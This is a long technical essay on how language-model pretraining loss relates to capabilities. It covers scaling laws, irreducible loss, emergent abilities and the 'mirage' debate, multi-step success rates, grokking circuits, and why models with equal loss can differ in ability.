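At a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's staff saw answers to questions that researchers had worked on for years appear one after another in the company's internal messaging. Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks people don't yet have tests for them. He calls the base model "an alien mind" and attributes most such surprises to pretraining.

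The loss drops by only 0.23 per token from a chatbot to a system that solves open problems, but the penalties add up over a text. On a file of 1,000 tokens, the total penalty is 230 lower, so the better model gives the complete file a probability about $10^{100}$ times higher.

The ladder describes what happened, and nobody used it to make predictions. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The abilities are also those of finished systems, and post-training changed a great deal between the first ChatGPT and the models that solve open problems. The same post points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from post-training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects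 that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the held-out text is small. Pachocki's ladder is therefore good evidence that large drops in loss and large gains in ability have occurred together at one company, but much weaker evidence that a loss of 0.69 will bring any particular ability.

### The scaling law and the irreducible loss

Developers know roughly what a lower loss will cost. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that a simple formula fitted the results:

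$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and endless text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The third is the loss due to the limited amount of text, which shrinks as $D$ grows. Researchers estimate the constants $E$, $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

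Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to small models trained on Dolma-3, an open collection of text. They obtained $E = 1.35$, $A = 205$, $a = 0.283$, $B = 16{,}597$ and $b = 0.435$. For a model with 300 million parameters that sees 6 billion tokens, this gives

$$L = 1.35 + \frac{205}{(3\times 10^{8})^{0.283}} + \frac{16{,}597}{(6\times 10^{9})^{0.435}} = 1.350 + 0.818 + 0.926 = 3.094$$

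Doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes four times as much computing, because each token passes through every parameter. The two shrinking terms fall to 0.672 and 0.685, which lowers the loss by 0.39 to 2.707. A second doubling would lower it by 0.30. Each fourfold increase in computing removes about 22% of the reducible loss, the part above $E$, so halving the reducible loss takes nearly 50 times as much computing.

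The returns on computing power always diminish if every point of loss has the same value, but the points closest to $E$ may be worth much more. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) gives one reason, based on Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's idea that lowering the loss is equivalent to lasting longer in a Turing test. In this test, an ideal judge knows how likely both humans and the model are to write any given text. The judge reads a text by a human and has to decide which of the two wrote it. Each token provides, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the divergence, which is the loss minus the entropy. If the judge starts at even odds and wants to reach 100 to 1, the evidence has to add up to ln 100, or about 4.6. Lowering the loss from 1.00 to 0.95 above the entropy raises the number of tokens the judge needs from about 4.6 to about 4.8, but lowering it from 0.10 to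 0.05 above the entropy raises the number from 46 to 92.

On this measure, halving a model's reducible loss always doubles the length of text over which it passes for a human, however small the drop looks on a chart. A model that stays convincing for 92 tokens can imitate a paragraph, and one that stays convincing for 10,000 can imitate a scientific paper, which requires planning and consistency.

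Writing a whole paper that passes for human work is probably much harder than being useful to a scientist. Liu calculated in January 2024 that a model able to produce human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global economic output. Within three years of that estimate, OpenAI's models were solving open mathematical problems at a tiny fraction of the cost. A model can find a proof without writing like a mathematician, so the length of text it can convincingly imitate is a better guide to the direction of progress than to when a given ability will arrive.

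Nobody knows $E$ for real text, which is the bigger practical difficulty. People can't rerun the writing of the internet to see how often each sentence would have ended differently, so they infer $E$ from how the loss curve bends, usually at losses well above it. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data they recovered from one of the original charts, and got 1.82. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two versions predict almost the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97. Their estimates of the reducible part differ much more, at 0.25 in the original and 0.16 in the refit.

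Newer estimates of $E$ are no more certain. Qin and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 1.6. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law repeatedly, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The fitted curves agreed closely over the range of the data but diverged beyond it, because the estimates of $E$ varied widely.

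The fitted floor also depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same 200 million tokens of web text and estimated the loss that each method would approach with unlimited compute. The estimate was 3.43 for the best single models. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered it to 3.34, and better settings for those models lowered it to 3.27. Rerunning the single-model experiments with different random seeds changed the estimate by at most 0.02, so chance doesn't explain the differences. With so little text, part of each figure reflects a shortage of data and not the entropy of the language. But the floor changed with the method even on the same text, so a floor fitted to one method can't be the limit for every method.

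Pachocki acknowledges that the entropy of OpenAI's test text is unknown, and thinks small improvements close to it could bring very large gains. How people should read the ladder depends heavily on this entropy, which is the floor for the loss. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the reducible loss, about twice the share OpenAI removed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If it were 0.20, the same step would remove 12.5%.

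### Task scores that follow loss

The theory leaves open whether ordinary models, far from the floor, get better at tasks as their loss falls. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested this on 31 public models from many organisations. They measured how well each model compressed recently collected text, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and compared this with its average score on benchmarks. The 12 benchmarks covered three areas, each with matching text: web pages for knowledge and common sense, code for programming, and mathematical papers for mathematics. In each area the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 between the bits a model needed to encode the text and its score.

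A correlation across public models can't show what causes it. Larger models from better-funded developers may have both a lower loss and more training on questions like those in the benchmarks. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by training the models themselves in controlled experiments.

Qin and colleagues published a study in July 2026 that mainly asked what to do when computing power grows faster than the supply of text. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens of fresh text from Dolma-3. Some models read the text once. Others read the same text repeatedly, in some cases 64 times, or read it alongside paraphrases that another small language model had written as questions, tables and other formats. Models trained in these different ways can reach the same loss. For example, a small model that reads a large amount of fresh text can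 reach the same loss as a larger one that rereads a short text many times.

They then tested the models on guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), picking a sensible continuation (HellaSwag), answering elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) and two kinds of reading comprehension (RACE and SQuAD). When they plotted average accuracy against loss in bits per byte, the runs from every strategy and size fell on a single curve, so knowing how a model had reached its loss barely helped predict its score.

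The models were too weak for harder tests, with accuracy close to chance on GSM8K's school arithmetic, TriviaQA's trivia questions and HumanEval's programming problems. Qin and colleagues therefore measured how many bits per byte the models needed to encode the correct answer, and these results also fell on one curve. This curve is weaker evidence about capability because it compares one kind of prediction error with another. A model can give the right program a higher probability than before and still never write it. Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss alone is enough to predict downstream capability, whatever the training settings, but five fairly easy tests of small models cannot establish a claim that broad.

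Kim and colleagues ran a similar check on methods they had designed only to lower the loss. Their best group of models, whose predictions they averaged, also scored 9% higher than their best conventionally trained model on three tests of everyday physics and school science.

### The data choose the curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested many factors that could shift a model off the curve. They looked at how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on other texts and on downstream tasks. This relationship depended on the pretraining data, while the model's size, the tokenizer and the settings of the training algorithm had little effect. Even switching from transformers like Llama to state-space models, which have a quite different design, made little difference.

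Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, turn this finding into a general principle, which they call the perplexity–capability correspondence. For a given task, it amounts to

$$\text{score} = f_{\text{data}}(L)$$

The training data determine the curve $f$ that relates loss to score, and a model's loss determines its position on that curve. More parameters, a better architecture or a better-tuned training run all move a model along the same curve, and only a change of data moves it to another one. Two models with the same training data and the same loss should therefore have about the same abilities, even if nobody could have predicted what those abilities would be.

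Lourie and colleagues take this principle mostly from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but they also ran a small test of it. They trained two versions of the transformer that differ in where they put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. They trained each version at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, with at least 128 combinations of settings at each size. When they plotted accuracy against loss on a few tasks easy enough for such small models, including the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, both versions followed the same trend.

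This principle helps a researcher who wants to improve a model without forecasting what it will be able to do. If a new architecture reaches every level of loss with less computing power on the same data, it should also reach every ability on the curve with less computing power. The researcher can compare architectures by loss, on models small enough to train in under an hour, and check a few task scores to confirm that the correspondence still holds. Forecasting by loss also avoids some of the problems with forecasting task scores directly from size and computing power. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

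Qin, Kim, Lourie and their colleagues trained models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, so applying their results to the largest systems is an extrapolation. Pachocki's ladder and Raschka's observation that loss still tracks performance in real use suggest that the extrapolation holds at least roughly.

The results also depend on the pretraining data being the same or similar. Qin and colleagues took all their fresh text from one collection, and their paraphrases were versions of documents in it. Lourie and colleagues state that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and they limit their method to research that keeps the data fixed. The models Huang and colleagues studied came from many developers, but those developers drew heavily on the same public web, which may be why a single line fitted the models so well.

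It is much less clear that OpenAI's 13 models meet this condition. They span about four years, and developers keep changing what they train models on. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from choices such as how much code to include. Since OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase, adding code to the training text would probably lower the measured loss directly but do much less to improve the model's history or French. Part of the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 may therefore be a move from one curve to another, and we can't tell how large that part is from the published losses alone.

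## How a smooth fall in loss can become a sudden gain on a task

Even when a single curve relates loss to score across models, that curve can be flat for a long stretch and then steep. Loss may fall steadily over several generations of a model while the score on some task stays near zero and then passes 50% within a generation or two. The cause can be the way people score the task, wrong answers that compete with the right one, the averaging that produces the loss, or something inside the network.

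### Tasks that need every step right

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and a single error ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors at different steps are independent, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

For a task of 20 steps, a single-step reliability $p$ of 0.90 gives a success rate of 12%, 0.95 gives 36% and 0.99 gives 82%. Raising $p$ by a tenth, from 0.90 to 0.99, therefore increases the success rate almost sevenfold.

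The penalty for a step is $-\ln p$, so the success rate can also be written as $e^{-n \times \text{penalty}}$. The table shows five imaginary models, each with half the penalty of the one before.

| Penalty per step | Chance of getting one step right | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 67% | 14% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 0.20 | 82% | 37% | 1.8% | almost 0 |
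| 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 88% | 61% | 8% |

On a test of 100 twenty-step problems, the first model would almost certainly score 0, the second about 2 and the last about 61, even though each model improved on the previous one by the same factor. Halving the penalty also doubles the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing, which may be one reason time horizons grow exponentially.

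Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. Multiplying the steps' probabilities still gives the exact success rate if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps went right. But the formula is inaccurate when it uses one average $p$ for problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of a set of 20-step problems and 80% of the steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 90%, which suggests a success rate of 12%, but it solves all of the easy problems and about 1% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. When errors cluster like this, the success rate is higher than the formula predicts, and it usually rises more gradually because the model learns to solve easy problems before hard ones.

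The calculation changes more when a model can correct its own errors. If it repairs a share $c$ of them, the chance that a step ends up right is $p + (1-p)c$. With $p$ at 0.90, repairing half of the errors raises the success rate on 20 steps from 12% to 36%, and repairing 90% of them raises it to 82%. A model that learns to check its work can therefore complete long tasks much more often without making fewer mistakes on its first attempt. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as sending an email to the wrong person, and on tasks with many such steps the success rate stays closer to what it would be without correction.

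### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which models seemed to gain an ability all at once. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing until models reach a certain scale, and then rises well above it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

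Such jumps can mislead experts. When shown one example, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault and suggested a different one. PaLM, a larger Google model of the same general type, later scored above chance. It used about eight times as much computing as a smaller PaLM that had failed, but a chart can make that increase look small because researchers usually plot computing on a logarithmic scale.

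Wei and colleagues noticed that scoring might explain part of the pattern. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the right answers was already falling in models whose scores hadn't improved. But they considered this at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on tests where the model picks one option from a list and has no chain of steps to complete.

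In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that a model's error rate on each token falls smoothly with size, and that many apparent jumps in ability come from the metric researchers use. One of their examples is the formula $p^n$, which gives the chance of getting all $n$ tokens right if each is right with probability $p$. The formula assumes that the tokens are independent, which they say in a footnote "is not true", but its curves still look like the published ones.

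*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, performance on long answers appeared to jump as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, performance improved steadily. The explanation also implies that small models should succeed occasionally, but too rarely for a short test to detect. On a larger set of test problems, every model did better than chance even under the strict scoring. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as $p^n$ predicts, where $p$ is the probability of getting each token right and $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

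In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified by hand occurred under two metrics. These were exact match with a stored answer and standard multiple-choice marking, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Under the second metric, the score on a one-step question can jump when the right option narrowly overtakes a wrong one, which answers part of Wei and colleagues' objection. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also note that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some will appear to show jumps by chance.

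"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes how researchers created sudden gains on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct photographs suddenly.

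Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, claiming only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models can't have any. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

The best reply to the paper is that people often need all-or-nothing success. If the right sum is 8,924 and a model answers 8,914, three of the four digits are right, but the answer is useless to an accountant. A program with one wrong line may not run. For someone who wants working programs, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 61% is a sudden gain in what the model can do for them, even if the probability of each token improved smoothly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric arguably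 depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements have such thresholds.

A smoother metric can make the practical jump less surprising, though the jump still happens. A developer with only the first two models in the table would learn little from their scores of about 0% and 2% on the 20-step test, but more from their penalties of 0.40 and 0.20. If the penalty keeps halving, and the formula connecting it to the score is roughly right, the next three models should score about 14%, 37% and 61%. However, Wei and colleagues had the losses for their six tasks and still could not say at what scale the scores would start to rise.

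Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under a right-or-wrong metric but gradually under a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

### A threshold in the loss

Some thresholds remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on 12 sets of questions repeatedly during training and compared its scores with its loss at the time. On each test, models of all three sizes followed the same curve of score against loss.

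On eight of the tests, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of those problems. Du and colleagues suspect that scores on these four rose later because the tests are harder. They also trained 28 smaller models, on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of these stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

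Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold was an artefact of right-or-wrong marking. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the right option, which can rise gradually. This probability also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to make jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The score improved above the threshold, but Du and colleagues show how this can happen without the model learning anything about the questions. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on option A. On a test with four options, each right equally often, its Brier score averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, but neither model can tell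 a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues therefore count only improvements that bring the score below 0.75. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the shape of the metric matters less than how the score compares with the baseline for the task.

This is good evidence that some thresholds are not just a product of strict marking. However, Du and colleagues found that scores start to climb gradually below a loss of 2.2, rather than jumping. They also applied the continuous measures only to the two exams. GSM8K requires several steps of reasoning and an exact final answer, so $p^n$ could still explain why scores on it stayed flat for so long.

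The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the tokenizer and mix of text that Du and colleagues used, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's losses on its own code. Du's team also warns that larger models might not have more such thresholds.

### Right answers and tempting wrong ones

A model can give the right option a higher probability than before and still not choose it, because the wrong options may have gained as much or more. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They traced each step of the calculation from the log-probability of the right answer, which is the negative of its loss, to the final score.

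At each step, they measured how closely the score on each question tracked the computing power used in training. The results below are for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

1. The calculation starts from the log-probability of the right answer, among everything the model could have written. For about 90% of the questions, its correlation with computing power was above 0.75.
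2. Taking the exponential turns the log-probability into an ordinary probability. This doesn't change the order of the models, so their rank correlation with computing power stays the same.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the right answer's share among them. Only about 40% of the questions now had a correlation above 0.75.
4. Accuracy gives 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't. The correlations weakened again.

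Most of the predictability is lost at the third step, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The right option has half of the total, and the model answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.06, three times as much, so its loss on that answer is 1.1 lower. But it also gives one wrong option 0.08 and the other two 0.01 each. The right option's share of the total falls to 37.5%, and the larger model answers incorrectly.

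As computing power grew, the models generally gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong options, probably because they got better at recognising what an answer to such a question looks like. For any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Even the right option's share of the total probability across the options doesn't always determine whether the model answers correctly. A share above 50% guarantees a correct answer, but a smaller share doesn't. If the right option has 40%, the model is right when the others have 20% each, but wrong when one of them has 50%.

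Schaeffer and colleagues explain that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a large benchmark. Whether a shift in probability changes the mark depends on which wrong option receives it and how close that option is in probability to the right one, so shifts in opposite directions need not offset each other. The average probability of wrong options across a benchmark is a poor guide to the probability of the most probable wrong option on any one question.

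The same mechanism can produce a sudden gain. If the right option is just behind the leading wrong option on many questions, a small improvement can put it ahead on all of them at about the same loss. If the right options move ahead at widely different losses, the benchmark score rises gradually. TruthfulQA tests whether models answer questions truthfully, using questions that its designers chose because GPT-3 got them wrong. Wei and colleagues report that the smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher model did no better than chance on it, while the largest scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

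The 2024 study also weakens the 2023 paper's suggestion to use continuous metrics such as the Brier score for forecasting, although Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo worked on both. It found that the Brier score tracks computing power no better than the right option's share does, because both depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues think researchers might forecast better by predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they leave open whether anyone can do so accurately.

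### What the average hides

Because the loss is an average, a change that decides whether a solution works may barely affect it. Suppose a 1,000-token program is correct except perhaps at one place, where the model must choose between "less than" and "less than or equal to". If the probability of the right choice rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the model's success rate rises from 20% to 90%. The penalty on that token falls from 1.61 to 0.11 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms), which lowers the program's average loss by only about 0.0015 nats. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell by more than that in an average month between 2022 and early 2026.

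Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that loss curves may consist almost entirely of small events like this. In their model, predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. Some are useful constantly and others very rarely, and networks learn the most useful ones first. If $k$ is a quantum's place in that order, the share of tokens that depend on it is

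$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that sets how quickly usefulness declines. A token has an average penalty of $b$ before the network learns the relevant quantum and $a$ afterwards. Once the network has learned the first $n$ quanta, the only avoidable loss left is $(b-a)\,p_k$ for each of the remaining ones, and adding those up gives

$$L_n - a \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

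This has the same form as the scaling laws researchers observe. The model learns each quantum suddenly, but each one lowers the total loss so little that the curve looks smooth.

To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network receives a string of 100 random bits and has to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even. Additional bits identify the subtask, but the network has to learn the positions. Knowing only two of the three is no better than guessing. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.4, which makes the hundredth subtask about 630 times rarer than the first.

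On each subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common subtask to the least common, so the average loss over all the subtasks fell smoothly. We can calculate from the experiment's settings that the hundredth most common subtask makes up about 0.055% of the examples. When a network learns it, accuracy on that subtask rises from 50% to 100%, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0004.

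The evidence that ordinary language works this way is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined about 10 million tokens of ordinary text with Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. The loss fell sharply at one model size for some tokens, but for most it fell at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those tokens depend on many quanta. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because the researchers had only one training run at each size.

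Later work supports parts of the theory and disputes others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in the frequency of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but its model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, loss could fall smoothly without many sudden gains on subtasks. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

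According to the theory, a task's score jumps if the task depends on one quantum, or on several that the network learns at about the same time. The score rises steadily if the network learns the required quanta at widely spread points in training.

### A circuit that forms before the score moves

In the examples so far, the loss on held-out text fell smoothly and only the task score jumped. In some small networks, the held-out loss itself stays high for a long time and then drops sharply, even though the network has been changing internally throughout. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens in one case.

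Researchers trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, which is 150 minus 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised all the training pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

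By examining the trained network, Nanda and colleagues found that it adds by rotation. It converts each number into an angle, combines the two angles, and compares the result with every possible answer $c$. The score for each answer is a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each term is 1, its highest possible value, when $c$ is the right answer. The network uses five values of $k$, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998, but with $k = 35$ the same answer gets −0.99, which rules it out.

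The researchers confirmed this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's output was mostly noise.

They could then measure how far this mechanism, or circuit, had developed at each point in the training run. The restricted loss is calculated with only the five frequencies kept in the output, to measure how well the circuit would do without the rest of the network. The excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. If the excluded loss rises, the network has come to rely on the circuit for answers it used to get from memory.

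Training had three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data and did not use the five frequencies. The circuit formed from then until about pass 9,400. During this phase, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss suddenly dropped only in the third phase, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network discarded what it had memorised.

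The delay occurs because the memorised solution interferes with the circuit. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes memorisation as noise that badly hampers the general method until the network removes it. Weight decay, a training setting that steadily pulls parameters towards zero, causes this removal because the circuit needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok at all. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough training data, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell together.

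That last result is a reason for caution in extending these findings to large language models, which read most of their training text only once and so have much less opportunity to memorise it. Du and colleagues still see a possible connection, because a model may already have mastered one pattern, such as addition, while still far from learning the rest of its training text.

### Attempts to predict the next jump

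Nanda and colleagues could not have used the two measures of the addition circuit to forecast the change, because calculating them required the five frequencies, which they found by studying the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when such a change will come.

The measures also don't transfer easily. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied other kinds of modular arithmetic and found that the best indicator of progress differs between addition and multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit even for addition. A developer watching for one circuit could miss another that performs the same task.

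Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability from how often it would help to predict the training text. In the simplest version of their theory, a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill, so a skill that helps with one token in ten million takes ten times as much text to learn as one that helps with one token in a million. Nobody has a list of such skills with their frequencies, but Michaud and colleagues took a first step by grouping 10,000 tokens by which of a small model's parameters training would adjust to predict each one better. Many of the groups made sense, such as a group of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. But the method used only tokens that the model already predicted confidently and correctly, so it finds skills the model has rather than those a larger model will gain.

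*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of a change under way by tracking several continuous quantities during training, including the word length and vocabulary of the models' output. Several of these shifted abruptly at the same moment. None of these quantities depends on marking answers right or wrong, so the result suggests a real reorganisation inside the models. The method detects the change as it happens but does not predict it.

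Measuring the parts of a task separately may give earlier warning of a sudden gain. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several number sequences that interrupted one another. A label marked the return of each sequence, and the model had to resume it where it had stopped. To predict the first item after a label, the model had to recall which sequence the label referred to. It could predict the second item from the first and the earlier text, without using the label. The models learned to predict the second item much earlier in training than the first, and used separate circuits for the two predictions.

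Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave translation tasks to versions of OLMo, an open language model, saved at different stages of its training. The model could continue a translation correctly before it could reliably start one, so $p$ in the earlier formula was not the same at every step. If a model has a 5% chance of getting the first token right and a 95% chance for each of the next four, it produces the whole answer about 4% of the time. When the first chance rises to 95%, the success rate jumps to 77%. Scoring each token separately would show early on that the model could do most of the task, but the timing of the jump would still depend on when the model learned to start the answer.

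## Why models with equal loss can differ in ability

A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. A single Z in a test text therefore makes the model's average loss, and so its perplexity, infinite, however well it predicts the rest. The model could still be excellent at mathematics, because it can nearly always word an answer without the letter. Ivanov gives this example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), a study of models whose parameters anyone can download.

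The example also works with finite numbers. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of $10^{-100}$. The penalty on each is 230, which adds 0.23 to the average loss. The model's only limitation is that it can't write words like "zebra", yet this increase is as large as the drop in loss between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and its models that solve open problems.

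This proves that a model with high loss can still be capable, but nobody trains models to avoid a letter, so loss and capability may still be strongly correlated in practice. In the same study, Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models from the log-perplexity of their base models and their release dates, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores.

Ordinary pretraining can produce base models with the same loss but different abilities. They may have learned different skills from different data, or the training algorithm may have found different parameters that predict equally well. Some base models also improve more with later training than others.

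### The same average from different data

Good predictions on one kind of text can offset poor predictions on another in a model's average loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two 417-million-parameter Llama models on about 8 billion tokens. One learned from C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web, and the other from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Both had an average loss of 3.58 on held-out text from five collections. The table shows their losses on the correct answers to benchmark questions, where lower is better.

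| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 5.33 | 2.24 |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 5.63 | 5.26 |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 6.25 | 5.73 |
| Continuing an everyday passage (HellaSwag) | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 3.76 | 3.96 |

The model trained on educational pages was much better than the one trained on C4 at predicting exam answers, and slightly worse at predicting what happens in everyday situations. Its average loss over the five tests was 4.04, against 4.78 for the C4 model. Switching from Llama to Mamba, which has a very different design, while still training on C4 lowered the average only from 4.78 to 4.75.

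Whether two models have equal loss also depends on the text used to measure it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined models that another team had trained on either C4 or RedPajama, a broader collection. When they measured loss on web text, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at HellaSwag for the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code, so a model trained on C4 has to be stronger in general to predict code equally well. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

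This may matter less for large commercial models. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the choice of dataset hardly changed the results. Large developers all train on broad mixtures that include plenty of code, so a model that predicts one kind of data well usually predicts the others well too.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted how often scores follow a smooth scaling law. They looked for tasks on which the score is close to

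$$\text{score} = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

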